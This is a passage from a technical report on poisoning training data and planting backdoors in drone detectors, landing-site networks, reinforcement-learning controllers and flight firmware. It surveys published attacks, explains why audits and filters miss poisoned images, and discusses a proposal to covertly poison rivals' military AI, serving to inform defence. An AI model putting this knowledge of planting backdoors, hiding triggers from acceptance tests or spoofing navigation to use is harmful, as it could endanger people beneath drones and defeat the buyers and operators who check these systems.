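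Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no such hashes. Checking hashes also rejects harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Hashes also give no protection if a picture was already poisoned when the maintainers collected it.

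This attack doesn't work on VisDrone as Ultralytics supplies it, because developers download the images as complete archives. It matters more for drones that use general-purpose vision models trained on images from across the web.

### Whether the buyer can inspect the data

A buyer who has the training images might reply that the simplest defence is to look at them. For a large collection the arithmetic is discouraging. Take 100,000 images, of which 50 are poisoned. If an auditor checks 500 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned image is

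1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 22 per cent.

To raise this to 95 per cent, the auditor has to check about 6,000 images. At five seconds per bounding box, that would take roughly 580 hours for images as crowded as VisDrone's.

The auditor must also recognise the poisoned image. If reviewers catch only 14 per cent of the clean-label poisons they see, in line with the 86 per cent that the annotators missed, the chance of catching one in a sample of 500 drops to about 3 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, they would need to check more than 40,000 images. Even a reviewer who looked at all 100,000 would find only about seven of the 50 poisons. Those seven would be hard to pick out, because reviewers who perform close to chance also flag many clean images.

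Inspection is more useful against false labels, and against attacks that need a large share of the data. With 20 per cent of TNO's training set poisoned, an auditor who looked at ten random images from it would have had an 89 per cent chance of seeing the patch.

### Automated filters

People cannot examine every image, so researchers have written software that searches for suspicious ones. Most of these filters assume that poisoned images differ measurably from the rest, for example in how a trained network represents them internally.

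Han and colleagues compared several filters on a collection of 100,000 images that included 250 clean-label poisons, intended to make a classifier misread one chosen picture. Their own filter, SAGE, compares each training image with a small set that an expert has marked as clean or poisoned, and removes the image if the ones it most resembles are mainly poisoned. Deep k-NN removes an image if its label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbours. EPIC drops images that affect the model's weights differently from other images, and Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean.

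| Filter | Poisons found, of 250 | Clean images removed | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% | 61.5% |
| SAGE | 126 | 61 | 10% | 61.7% |
| Deep k-NN | 78 | 143 | 20% | 55.8% |
| Meta-Sift | 3 | 997 | 50% | 58.7% |
| EPIC | 87 | 39,949 | 30% | 55.7% |

The best filter found only half of the poisoned images. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so SAGE's improvement from 30 to 10 per cent means two successful attacks instead of six, and chance could account for part of that difference. The comparison also puts Meta-Sift at a disadvantage. Zeng and colleagues designed it to pick out a small group of images that are safe to trust, and report that it did so without error against a wide range of attacks. Han and colleagues used its ranking in reverse, to choose which 1,000 images to discard.

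SAGE did much better on CIFAR-10, where it found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test of this kind and removed no more than 2 per cent of the training set. It needed only 22 verified images, but two of them were confirmed poisons from the attack being tested, which a buyer who only suspects poisoning would not have.

Other filters need an entirely clean reference set and can fail badly without one. One filter that Zeng and colleagues tested caught 99.95 per cent of poisoned images when it had 100 clean images for comparison, but only 3 per cent when one of the 100 was poisoned.

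A filter that works against one attack may fail against another. In Han and colleagues' backdoor tests, Activation Clustering cut one attack's success rate from 91 to 4 per cent but left another's at 94 per cent. FLARE cut the success rates of all four attacks to about 10 per cent or less, but it discarded so much good data that the model's accuracy fell to between 46 and 55 per cent.

These tests all used classifiers, and Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences for whole-image classification do not necessarily work on detectors. AutoDetect, the filter that Liezenga and colleagues built for detector datasets, searches for pasted patches. Its network learns to compress and rebuild ordinary photographs, and it tends to rebuild patches poorly because they are unlike anything in those photographs. On the military vehicle images, the filter scored a randomly chosen patched image as more suspicious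 than a randomly chosen clean one about 94 per cent of the time.

That is a good score, but half of the test images contained a patch. In a set of 100,000 images with 50 poisoned, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean images would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check every flagged image to find at most 50 poisoned ones. AutoDetect also isn't designed to find false labels or changes spread thinly across a whole picture.

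### Who might want to do this

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, makes the clearest published case for poisoning military data in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). He argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of rivals' military AI, and he names China and Russia. One of his examples is an enemy drone that misidentifies American vehicles. He would treat this as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He thinks an engineer working inside the rival's programme would have the best chance of success, though this would also be the hardest and riskiest method.

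Conti's article is a proposal and does not report that any such operation has taken place. A note says the views are his own and not necessarily those of the Army or the Defense Department. Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* repeats many of his points but claims that the US military "is now deploying" the tactic. It offers no evidence for this beyond his proposal.

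Conti also expects rivals to do the same. He considers the United States particularly exposed because its military and related industries use open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets. He writes that adversaries are developing poisoning attacks but gives no example.

Other warnings tend to go further than their evidence. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) asserts that adversaries are poisoning the models that defence analysts rely on, then says it is unclear whether the US defence department has encountered the problem in its own systems. A January 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute calls data poisoning real and cites an image recogniser that mistook turtles for rifles and a Tesla that steered towards oncoming traffic. In both cases, researchers had fooled a trained model with unusual inputs, without touching its training data. ExecutiveGov describes a better-documented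 campaign, in which the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites tried to get chatbots to repeat its propaganda. Researchers later found popular chatbots citing its pages. But that campaign involved text, and a chatbot can cite a page it found through a web search without having trained on it.

A government that poisoned a public dataset such as VisDrone could not control which drones were affected, and it might harm its own country's developers, who can download the same files. Poisoning the data at a labelling contractor or module maker that supplies one customer would be more precise, and fewer outsiders would see the data.

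## Hidden triggers in models that detect objects and landing sites

Researchers have planted backdoors in detectors for people, vehicles and traffic signs, and in a network that assesses landing sites. Some only poisoned the training data, while others controlled the whole training run. All the work took place in research settings, and much of it used still images.

### Training for two goals at once

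Let T(x) stand for the image x with the trigger added, and y* for the answer the attacker wants. Training a backdoored model means finding weights w that make this total small:

Σ ℓ( f(x; w), y ) + Σ ℓ( f(T(x); w), y* )

The left sum covers clean images and their correct answers, and the right sum covers triggered images and the attacker's answers. *DETOUR* writes the objective in essentially this form. As with the relabelled cars, the two goals need not conflict much. An attacker who only supplies data slips triggered images into the training set, and the buyer's own software then lowers both sums. An attacker who runs the training can also change the weight of each sum or add terms that the buyer never sees.

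*Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines a successful backdoor with two thresholds. The average error on clean images must stay at or below a limit β, which keeps the backdoor hidden. The average error on triggered images must exceed the error on clean images by at least α, which makes the backdoor useful to the attacker. Under this definition, the attacker can succeed with any kind of wrong answer that raises the error enough when the trigger appears.

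### What an acceptance test measures

Researchers report two figures for a backdoored classifier, and Abbasi and colleagues define them as probabilities:

clean accuracy = P( f(x; w) = y )

attack success rate = P( f(T(x); w) = y* )

For a detector, developers usually replace clean accuracy with mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the marked box enough, often by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The score for each class reflects both how many real objects the detector found and how many of its boxes were correct. The mAP is the average of these scores over all classes.

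A buyer typically tests a model on labelled images that the developer did not use for training. If none of them contains the trigger, the test can only estimate clean accuracy. Adding more ordinary images makes that estimate more precise but does not measure the attack success rate. Even if the trigger appeared by accident in five of 5,000 images and worked every time, measured accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point, and two training runs on clean data can easily differ by more than that. To measure the attack success rate, the tester has to know the trigger or have a way to search for it.

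An average score can hide the damage even on triggered images. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained a detector to overlook people marked with a trigger. On triggered images, its score for the "person" class fell from 76.6 to 27.1, but its average over all 20 classes fell only from 76.7 to 74.5. A tester who had the trigger but looked only at the average might well have passed the model.

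### Wrong classes and missing boxes

In a misclassification attack, the detector still draws a box around the object but gives it the wrong class. In a disappearance attack, it draws no box. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that the two are closely related, because a detector in effect treats everything it does not report as one more class, "background", and an object that disappears has been misclassified as background.

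The effect of a missing box or a wrong label depends on the code that uses the boxes. The rescue drone would miss a person labelled as a bush, just as it would miss a person with no box. On a drone that looks for military vehicles, a tank labelled as a civilian car could be worse than a missing box, because the operator would get a definite but false report. The label matters less for avoiding collisions. A drone that steers around every box will avoid a tree labelled as a person, but it may fly into a tree its detector misses, unless another sensor picks it up.

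Chan and colleagues also tested triggers that make the detector report an object that isn't there, and triggers that change the class of everything in the picture.

Zhang and colleagues extended the disappearance attack to the whole scene, so that one trigger anywhere in view makes the detector miss every object. They also built an attack that floods the output with false boxes, which slows the detector down as it sorts through them. In a search operation, the false boxes would probably alert the operator at once, but a lack of detections would not, because most of the ground a search drone covers has nobody on it.

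### From a stop sign to a whole scene

The idea of a hidden trigger goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They trained a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed limit signs when a particular sticker was on the sign. A backdoored network could match the best available performance on the user's own test images. When they retrained the backdoored network for another task, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25 per cent on average.

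BadDet applied the idea to detectors five years later. Chan and colleagues used two common designs, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and two collections of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO. They poisoned between 10 and 30 per cent of the training images, depending on the effect they wanted. The trigger made false objects appear in more than 95 per cent of attempts and made a person disappear in 55 to 80 per cent. To check that the trigger wasn't just covering the person up, they ran the same images through clean models, which missed fewer than 5 per cent of the people.

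They also tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, which drone builders commonly rely on. They trained detectors on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images.

| Effect of the trigger | Faster R-CNN, before | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before | YOLOv3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false object appears | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| A marked object changes class | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
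| All objects change class | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |
| A marked person disappears | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the misclassification but left most of the disappearance, though the comparison is approximate because the "before" figures come from COCO test images and the "after" figures from VOC. Chan and colleagues explain that misclassification depends on how the model represents the object's class, which fine-tuning changes where the two datasets differ. After fine-tuning, the model still labelled 38 per cent of cars as people but only 5 per cent of televisions, because VOC's television class also includes computers and other screens.

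Aerial images differ from COCO images much more than VOC images do, so fine-tuning on aerial images may weaken a backdoor further, but Chan and colleagues' experiment doesn't test that.

Dunnett and colleagues re-examined this work and found that the usual measures had overstated the attacks' success. A detector can put two boxes on one object, one with the attacker's class and one with the correct class. When they trained the FCOS detector with BadDet's misclassification attack, it gave triggered objects the attacker's class 99 per cent of the time, which counts as near-perfect success. But it also reported the correct class for 76 per cent of them. If the triggered object were a person, the rescue drone would usually still have a correct box to fly to. With their own attack, BadDet+, the three detectors they trained on COCO still reported the correct class for no more than about 3 per cent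 of triggered objects.

BadDet+ made detectors miss 97 to 98 per cent of triggered COCO objects. Most of the earlier attacks rerun for comparison achieved between 29 and 80 per cent, although two versions of one attack did as well as BadDet+ on one detector. On clean images, BadDet+ lowered mAP by about one point on two detectors and six on the third. A buyer could notice a six-point loss only by knowing what a clean copy of the same model should score.

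BadDet+ requires an attacker with more access than BadDet did. Dunnett and colleagues poisoned half of the training images and also changed the error that the training software minimises, which somebody who only supplies data cannot do. They argue that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. When they raised the share of poisoned images in the earlier disappearance attacks, the attacks barely became more successful unless the detector performed much worse on clean images. If they are right, the supplier of a finished model is a more serious threat than a dishonest annotator, and handing over the training images would not be enough to rule out a backdoor, because the decisive change might be in the training code.

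*DETOUR* deals with a different weakness, the attack's dependence on where the trigger appears in the picture. Its experiments used DETR, a detector built on the transformer design best known from language models, trained on COCO. A BadNets-style attack trained with the trigger in one corner succeeded 94 per cent of the time when the trigger was in that corner, but only 21 per cent of the time on average across positions in the whole image. DETOUR used an ordinary household object as the trigger and trained the model on pictures of it in varied positions, sizes and views, which raised the average to 91 per cent.

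The attacker in DETOUR again controls the training, and poisons 30 per cent of the training images for misclassification and 70 per cent for disappearance. The score on clean images fell by about two points on average across six attack goals, but by almost eight points for one of them. The trigger was a real object, but the team pasted pictures of it into the test images digitally instead of photographing it in each scene.

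### The landing-site experiment

The experiment closest to a drone's actual work is *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025). The team flew a custom-built hybrid aircraft over various landing pads and extracted more than 5,000 images from its camera's video, with different lighting, obstacles and viewing angles. They used 60 per cent of the images for training, 20 per cent to check progress during training and 20 per cent for the final test.

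The team added a small pattern to 30 per cent of the training images and gave those images wrong labels, for example marking a safe landing zone as unsafe. The abstract describes a test of DroNet, a published network for steering drones by camera, but the network in the experiment is based on VGG16, an older image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The team first trained only the new layers for landing sites, then fine-tuned the last four layers of VGG16 as well. The finished network had about 15 million weights and was right on 96.4 per cent of clean test images and 73.3 per cent of those with the pattern.

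The fall of 23 points suggests that the network learned to respond to the pattern. But a large share of the training images, 30 per cent or at least 900, were poisoned, so the result is weak evidence of what an attacker could do by altering only a few. An auditor who checked ten training images at random would have had a 97 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one, though they might not have noticed the small pattern. The result is more relevant to a supplier who trains the network privately and delivers only the weights.

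The 73.3 per cent is also an overall accuracy, and it doesn't reveal the attack success rate. Suppose the attacker wants the answer "unsafe". A triggered picture of a pad that really is unsafe then counts as correct whether or not the backdoor works, so only the safe pads can show its effect. If the network makes its usual 3.6 per cent of errors on the rest, the attack success rate follows from the share of triggered test images that the attacker is trying to change:

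| Share of triggered images the attacker wants to change | Attack success rate that would give 73.3% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 96% |

The published figure could therefore come from a weak backdoor or an almost perfect one. Ahmari and colleagues report neither the success rate nor the mix of images that would show which.

The paper also reports no comparison with a network trained only on clean data. Such a network might also lose some accuracy on the patterned images, though a small pattern is unlikely to explain the whole 23-point drop. Neighbouring video frames look almost alike, and the paper does not mention keeping all the frames from one flight in the same part of the dataset. If near-copies of training images ended up in the test set, 96.4 per cent overstates how accurate the network would be on a pad that was not in its training data.

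The team flew only to collect images and added the pattern to them afterwards, so the network's outputs never affected whether an aircraft landed.

### Distance, angle, light and motion

An attacker can choose the exact size and colours of a trigger pasted into an image, but a real object used as a trigger looks different depending on the camera's position and the weather. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks trained with an unchanging trigger are far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance in the test image differs from training.

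Distance is probably the greatest obstacle for a trigger seen from the air. *DETOUR* tested a model trained on a trigger 50 pixels wide with the same trigger at other sizes. The attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time at the original size, but less than 10 per cent of the time when the trigger was 10 pixels wide, as it would appear from five times as far away. Zhang and colleagues tested physical triggers at distances of 1 to 5 metres and viewing angles from 15 to 165 degrees. Fixed patterns lost their effect as distance and angle changed. Triggers based on natural objects held up better because the team had varied their appearance during training.

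Drones usually work from much farther away than 5 metres. If a camera points straight down, sees 60 degrees from side to side and produces images 640 pixels wide, an object 30 centimetres across spans about 33 pixels from a height of 5 metres, but only about three from 50 metres. Dunnett and colleagues left out triggers smaller than four pixels. To span the 50 pixels that DETOUR used, an object seen from 50 metres would have to be about 4.5 metres wide. If the camera produced images 3,840 pixels wide and the model processed them at full resolution, the 30-centimetre object would span about 20 pixels from 50 metres.

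Distance gives the least protection during landing, because anything on or beside the pad, including a trigger, looks larger to the camera as the aircraft descends. This is also when a detection error could do the most damage.

There is less evidence on the effect of lighting. Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, report that backdoors in object detectors are not robust to changes in distance and lighting, and they altered the training to compensate. Image quality may be less of an obstacle. Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used everyday objects as triggers for face recognition and found that the attacks remained highly effective on compressed photographs. This could matter for a drone that sends compressed video to a ground station for analysis. However, the attacks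 succeeded less often as one of the triggers, an earring, moved off the face.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor on moving scenes. They filmed 19 videos in which the detector's box around a person vanishes when the person is near an ordinary T-shirt. They planted the backdoor in four detectors through outsourced data, outsourced training and pretrained weights, and all three routes worked. Dunnett and colleagues' doubts about poisoned data therefore don't apply to every target. In their disappearance tests, Dunnett and colleagues tried to hide objects of any class, whereas Ma and colleagues only had to hide people.

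The test footage closest to a drone's view comes from Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They placed physical triggers in real scenes and filmed traffic signs and vehicles from moving cars and drones. The usual poisoning method, which digitally adds the trigger to training images, works on classifiers but did not produce effective attacks on detectors in these videos. The researchers' own method, adapted to detectors, produced effective attacks. In their published demonstrations, detectors misclassify stop signs as 110 km/h signs and cars as motorcycles.

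Dunnett and colleagues later tested several attacks on images of real signs from Doan and colleagues' collection, with less clear-cut results. BadDet, which adds its triggers digitally, produced the attacker's class for 80 to 94 per cent of the signs, compared with 42 to 77 per cent for Doan and colleagues' method. But with BadDet, two of the four detectors also reported the correct class for more than 80 per cent of the signs. Whether that counts as an effective attack depends on how the vehicle handles two contradictory boxes, which may explain part of the disagreement.

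Nearly every attack in this comparison was less effective at making objects disappear with real triggers than with digital ones. The older attack in the table is a 2023 method that Dunnett and colleagues modified slightly.

| Detector | BadDet+, digital trigger | BadDet+, real trigger | Older attack, digital trigger | Older attack, real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 94% | 60% | 59% | 15% |
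| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 62% | 4% | 1% |
| DINO | 98% | 85% | 94% | 70% |
| YOLOv5 | 93% | 66% | 65% | 36% |

A success rate measured only with digital triggers is therefore likely to overstate how well the same backdoor would work in front of a camera. For BadDet+, the drop ranged from 13 to 34 points, so no single correction would convert the digital rate into the physical one. Even after the drop, BadDet+ hid well over half of the signs.

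### From recorded images to flight

These experiments show that a detector can pass ordinary tests and still respond to a hidden trigger, and that real objects can serve as that trigger, including in video taken from drones. However, the models in the aerial work by Ahmari and by Doan analysed recorded images. In flight, the model's output can change where the aircraft goes and therefore what the camera records next. Engineers call this a closed loop, and the success rate per image does not directly show how often an attack would succeed under those conditions.

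Landing software might accept a pad only if the network calls it safe in at least eight of ten frames. To make the drone accept an unsafe pad, an attacker would then need the trigger to work in at least eight frames. If frames are independent, a trigger that works in 27 per cent of them succeeds in fewer than one in a thousand approaches. At 50 per cent per frame, the attack succeeds in about 5 per cent of approaches, and at 96 per cent, in more than 99 per cent. These are the three per-frame success rates that fit Ahmari and colleagues' result, so the published accuracy doesn't show whether the danger is negligible or nearly certain.

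Successive frames are not independent because they show the same pad from almost the same angle in the same light, so a trigger that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Ten frames that give the same result are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear, and a rule that filters out random mistakes may do little against a backdoor.

A distance sensor may limit the harm by detecting an obstacle that the camera model has missed, and a pilot may be watching. The harm also depends on the type of error. If a backdoor makes safe pads look unsafe, as in Ahmari and colleagues' example, the drone may hover or divert until its battery runs low. If it makes an unsafe pad look safe, the drone could crash. Ahmari and colleagues report a single accuracy figure that does not separate the two errors.

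A flight test could answer much of this. A team would fly the same aircraft on the same approach many times, using a backdoored network and a clean one, each with and without the physical trigger, and count wrong landings rather than images the network got wrong.

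## Hidden functions in flight-control software and learned controllers

A backdoored detector can affect a flight only through the software that acts on its output. Flight-control software commands the motors directly, so anyone who can change it can ground, divert or crash a drone without any AI. Some newer designs also use a trained model for part of the steering, so a backdoor in that model can affect the motors much more directly.

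### What a vendor can change after the sale

Rout and Kumar explain that firmware runs the flight-control algorithms and carries out commands from the ground station. A vendor that can replace the firmware can therefore change what any command does. It needs only a list of boundaries and some ordinary code to block take-off in certain places.

Autel's December 2023 update did roughly this. DroneXL's *Chinese Drone Maker Takes Decisive Action to Curb Potential Violence* (2023) reproduces a notice attributed to the company. The notice lists no-fly zones covering all of Palestine, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and Myanmar, as well as Taiwan, Kashmir and what appears to be Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. Ten models and product lines were to receive the firmware within a week. According to the notice, owners inside the zones should not install it, because their drones would then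 be unable to fly and Autel could not help.

The vendor published a warning about the restriction in this update, which it would not have done if it had wanted to hide the function, so the restriction was not a backdoor. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes "forced updates" that disable drones in predefined zones, but owners could refuse this update if they gave up all later ones, including any security fixes.

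The public evidence for the episode is weaker than its prominence in US policy suggests. The Bureau cites DroneXL, which got the notice from Igor Bogdanov of Quadro_News and could not get Autel to confirm it directly. sUAS News published a similar text in *Geofencing coming to Autel products* (2023) and also got no reply from the company. A page on an Autel-branded sales site, Autelpilot's *Autel Drone is About To Update The Drone No-fly Zone*, gives weak support. None of these four sources describes a test of the updated firmware.

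The accounts also disagree about what the update does. According to the Bureau, a drone with the update would stop working once it entered a zone, whereas Autelpilot describes a drone that cannot take off there. The difference matters for safety because a drone that stops working in flight could fall on somebody. The accounts also do not establish that the Chinese government ordered the update. sUAS News wondered whether DJI had received "the same order", but the reason given in the notice is to keep Autel's products out of violent conflicts.

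DJI has used the same power to loosen restrictions. In January 2025, DJI (2025) announced that its US flight apps would replace its map of restricted areas with official aviation data and show the former no-fly zones as warnings. It had made similar changes in the European Union in 2024. People other than the vendor can also alter these limits. The Bureau points to a website that offers owners software to remove no-fly zones from several Chinese-made models.

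A digital signature would not show that an update is free of hidden functions, because a vendor can also sign an unwelcome update.

### Parts with their own connection

A drone may also contain parts that communicate without going through its main software. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked manufacturers to what extent sensors and other components can do this, and whether a component maker could disable a drone, or just the component it supplied, independently of the drone's manufacturer. It warned that someone could build a backdoor into a connectivity chip at the factory that is triggered when the drone is switched on, but it gave no example of this happening.

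The harm such a part could do depends on what it is wired to. A cellular modem that carries the pilot's commands could block them, and could forge them if the flight controller doesn't check who sent them. A battery with its own electronics could cut the power, and a satellite receiver could report a false position. A camera with its own radio could leak pictures, but it could steer the aircraft only if other software acted on its output. Keeping the drone's main computer offline does not necessarily disconnect any of these parts.

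### How a learned controller can carry a dormant behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. Training adjusts the program's weights so that it becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to a high total reward.

The trained program is called a policy. It takes in the current observation x, such as a camera image and the aircraft's speed, and returns an action, such as a turn. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defending such programs, defines a backdoored policy much as others define a backdoored detector, with actions in place of answers. With T(x) again standing for an observation that contains the trigger, the definition is in essence:

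π_backdoored(x) ≈ π_clean(x)

π_backdoored(T(x)) ≈ π_target(T(x))

Here π_target is the policy the attacker wants. According to *BehaviorGuard*, a trigger can be a single observation or can unfold over several steps. It may even be another machine's behaviour. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes a backdoor that any opponent who knows about it can activate through their own actions. For a drone, the trigger might be a nearby aircraft moving in a particular way.

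Because a policy works in a closed loop, a few bad actions can put the drone in a situation from which even a sound policy would not recover.

An attacker needs access to the training process. *PNAct* (2025) considers a user who outsources the training or downloads a finished policy, much as drone builders download detectors. Reinforcement learning adds another supplier, the company or project that provides the simulator.

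### Experiments on games and robots

*TrojDRL* (2019) describes what it calls the first attack of this kind, using six Atari video games. In the attacks meant to make the program take a chosen action, the team altered as few as 20,000 of 80 million game states during training, or 0.025 per cent, along with the matching rewards. In Breakout, they then measured how many game states passed before the program lost a life. With the trigger on screen, the backdoored program lasted 24 states on average, compared with 723 for a clean program. Without the trigger, the two performed about the same, lasting 660 and 613 states. An attacker who could alter only what the game sent back, and not the program's own actions, did almost as well.

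In SleeperNets, an attack from 2024, the attacker waits until the program has finished a stretch of training, then chooses which observations and rewards to corrupt. This requires access to the records on the training computer. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports several later experiments by SleeperNets' creators and compares the attack with a new one called Daze. The Daze attacker supplies the simulator and never sees or changes the rewards. Instead, the simulator makes the policy do badly whenever it responds to the trigger with anything other than the attacker's chosen action.

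The table gives results for Breakout, for a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper), and for simulated versions of two tasks for real wheeled robots. In Intersection, a robot has to cross without hitting another robot, and in Waiter, a robot carries a ball to a table. Success is the share of triggered states in which the policy took the attacker's action or came close to it. The scores measure how well the policy did its normal task.

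| Task | Score, no poisoning | SleeperNets success | SleeperNets score | Daze success | Daze score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 477 | 100% | 490 | 97.6% | 466 |
| Hopper | 2,085 | 7.5% | 1,932 | 94.1% | 2,322 |
| Intersection | 238 | 99.8% | 159 | 92.3% | 227 |
| Waiter | 441 | 74.5% | 404 | 93.2% | 393 |

SleeperNets works perfectly in a game with a few buttons but hardly at all on Hopper, whose joints, like a drone's motors, accept any value within a range. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt SleeperNets to such tasks themselves, so a different adaptation might work better. The Hopper trigger was also an artificial signal added to the policy's inputs, which nobody could show to a camera. On Waiter, Daze lowered the normal score by 11 per cent.

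The team then tested the Intersection and Waiter policies on real robots with depth cameras. When the trigger was in view, the Intersection robot accelerated into the other robot, and the Waiter robot turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. These runs show that a backdoor learned in simulation can work on a physical machine, but not how often, because the success rates in the table come from simulation.

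*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports another attack on a real wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3. It also points out that an attacker can usually alter only part of what a robot measures, a difficulty that would apply to drones as well. An object placed in front of a drone changes the camera image but not the gyroscope reading, so a policy that uses both may not respond as it did in training.

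Other attacks enter at different points in the supply chain. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* reports two backdoors, both tested in Atari experiments. One survives complete retraining of the policy because the flaw is in a software component, and the other needs no access to the training data. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that leaves a wheeled robot's controller unchanged and adds a small second network beside it. This network multiplies the wheel speeds by one in normal operation and by a different value when the trigger appears. An engineer who knew the intended design could spot the extra network, so this attack is easier to find than one spread through the controller's own weights.

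The simulator is also easier to examine than the policy. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators because a reviewer can read the code, but they admit that a reviewer could still miss tampering. Developers routinely randomize a simulator's images and physics so that policies learn to cope with the real world, and an attacker could hide the tampering among these variations.

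### Models that turn pictures and instructions into movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Most of the models that researchers have attacked control robot arms. *BadVLA* (2025) reports that a single visual trigger disrupted the movements produced by models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA across several tasks and robots. The models performed as usual when the trigger was absent. The attack assumes that the attacker trains the model for the user. It did not steer the models toward a particular movement, and the study left open whether an attacker could do so.

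Later in the same year, *AttackVLA* (2025) went further. It describes TabVLA, an attack that makes a robot open its gripper, and introduces another that aims to make the robot perform a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. *SilentDrift* (2026) exploits the fact that many of these models compute several movements from one observation of the scene and complete them before taking another. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) claims control over whole trajectories with only 1 per cent of the training data poisoned.

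These studies of learned controllers used games, simulated bodies, wheeled robots and robot arms. None of the experiments described here involved flying a drone with a backdoored controller.

However, models of this type have begun to fly. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) describes one with about a billion weights that runs on board a drone. It starts from Qwen3.5-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and predicts waypoints that a separate flight controller follows. The controller would fly to a wrong waypoint as smoothly as to a correct one. The team rendered all the images for the drone tasks by computer and collected 72,352 flight paths in simulation before testing the model in physical flight. The study does not concern backdoors, but it shows how much a drone's behaviour can depend on a base model and simulated environments that the buyer never sees.

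### A navigation attack that alters no model

In *SSD*, the best-known "backdoor" study on drone navigation, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) feed a drone false satellite positions and speeds, and change the falsification according to whether the drone is flying steadily or manoeuvring. They call this a backdoor by analogy, with the drone's own motion as the trigger, but the attack involves no learned model.

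The target is a Kalman filter, which is ordinary code that estimates where the drone is. It predicts the position from the accelerometers and gyroscopes, and then corrects the prediction with the satellite reading:

estimate = prediction + K × (satellite reading − predicted reading)

The gain K sets how much weight the filter gives the satellite reading. If an attacker adds an error δ to the reading, the estimate moves by K × δ, even though the filter is working as designed. Wang and colleagues found that the same false reading did more damage during a turn than in straight flight, which they attribute to the filter's less accurate predictions when the drone manoeuvres.

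Their attacker could deliver the false data by flying a second drone alongside and transmitting fake satellite signals, or by planting code in the drone through the supply chain. In both cases, the attacker knows the navigation algorithm, its settings and how the drone is moving, and can change only the position and speed that the satellite receiver reports. The algorithm is fairly easy to learn if the drone runs open-source code, but tracking the drone's motion from outside is much harder. Wang and colleagues put the chance of losing track of it at more than 73 per cent after a minute with one common detector. Planted code would avoid this problem because it could read the drone's motion directly, and it would then be a software backdoor in the usual sense.

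The team tested the attack on the position filter from PX4, along three modelled flight paths.

| Path | Duration | Average error, normal | Average error, attacked | Final error, normal | Final error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20 s | 0.95 m | 5.68 m | 1.80 m | 5.89 m |
| Spiral | 48 s | 1.31 m | 4.09 m | 1.78 m | 6.15 m |
| U-shape | 71 s | 1.46 m | 5.38 m | 0.95 m | 10.47 m |

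Wang and colleagues describe the average error as "increased by 425%", but 425% is the error under attack as a percentage of the normal error, so the increase was about 325 per cent. Five metres might not matter over a wheat field, but it could matter on a landing pad or beside a power line. The study reports no real flight.

### When a human takes over

A pilot can correct a hostile action only after noticing it, which may be hard in the navigation attack. A ground station that takes the drone's position from the corrupted filter would show the drone on its planned route. Someone watching the aircraft itself might see that it was off course, but not from a kilometre away. A sudden turn is easier to notice but leaves less time to respond. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres in the two seconds a pilot might need to react.

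The command to take over then has to reach the motors. If it passes through the companion computer, malicious code there can discard it. Connecting the pilot's radio receiver directly to the flight controller avoids this, but the flight controller's firmware still interprets the pilot's commands. If the vendor has changed that firmware to block flight in a certain area, as in Autel's update, the pilot cannot override the block with the sticks. A separate switch that cuts power to the motors bypasses the firmware, but the aircraft then falls on whatever is below.

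Override also fails if someone jams the radio link. The drone then falls back on its programmed response. The rescue drone described earlier waits ten seconds before it returns home, and at 10 metres per second it could travel 100 metres in that time while still under faulty control. The return flight also relies on the position estimate, so an attacker who jams the link and falsifies the satellite data can force the drone into a fail-safe that steers by the false position.

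### Cross-checks between sensors

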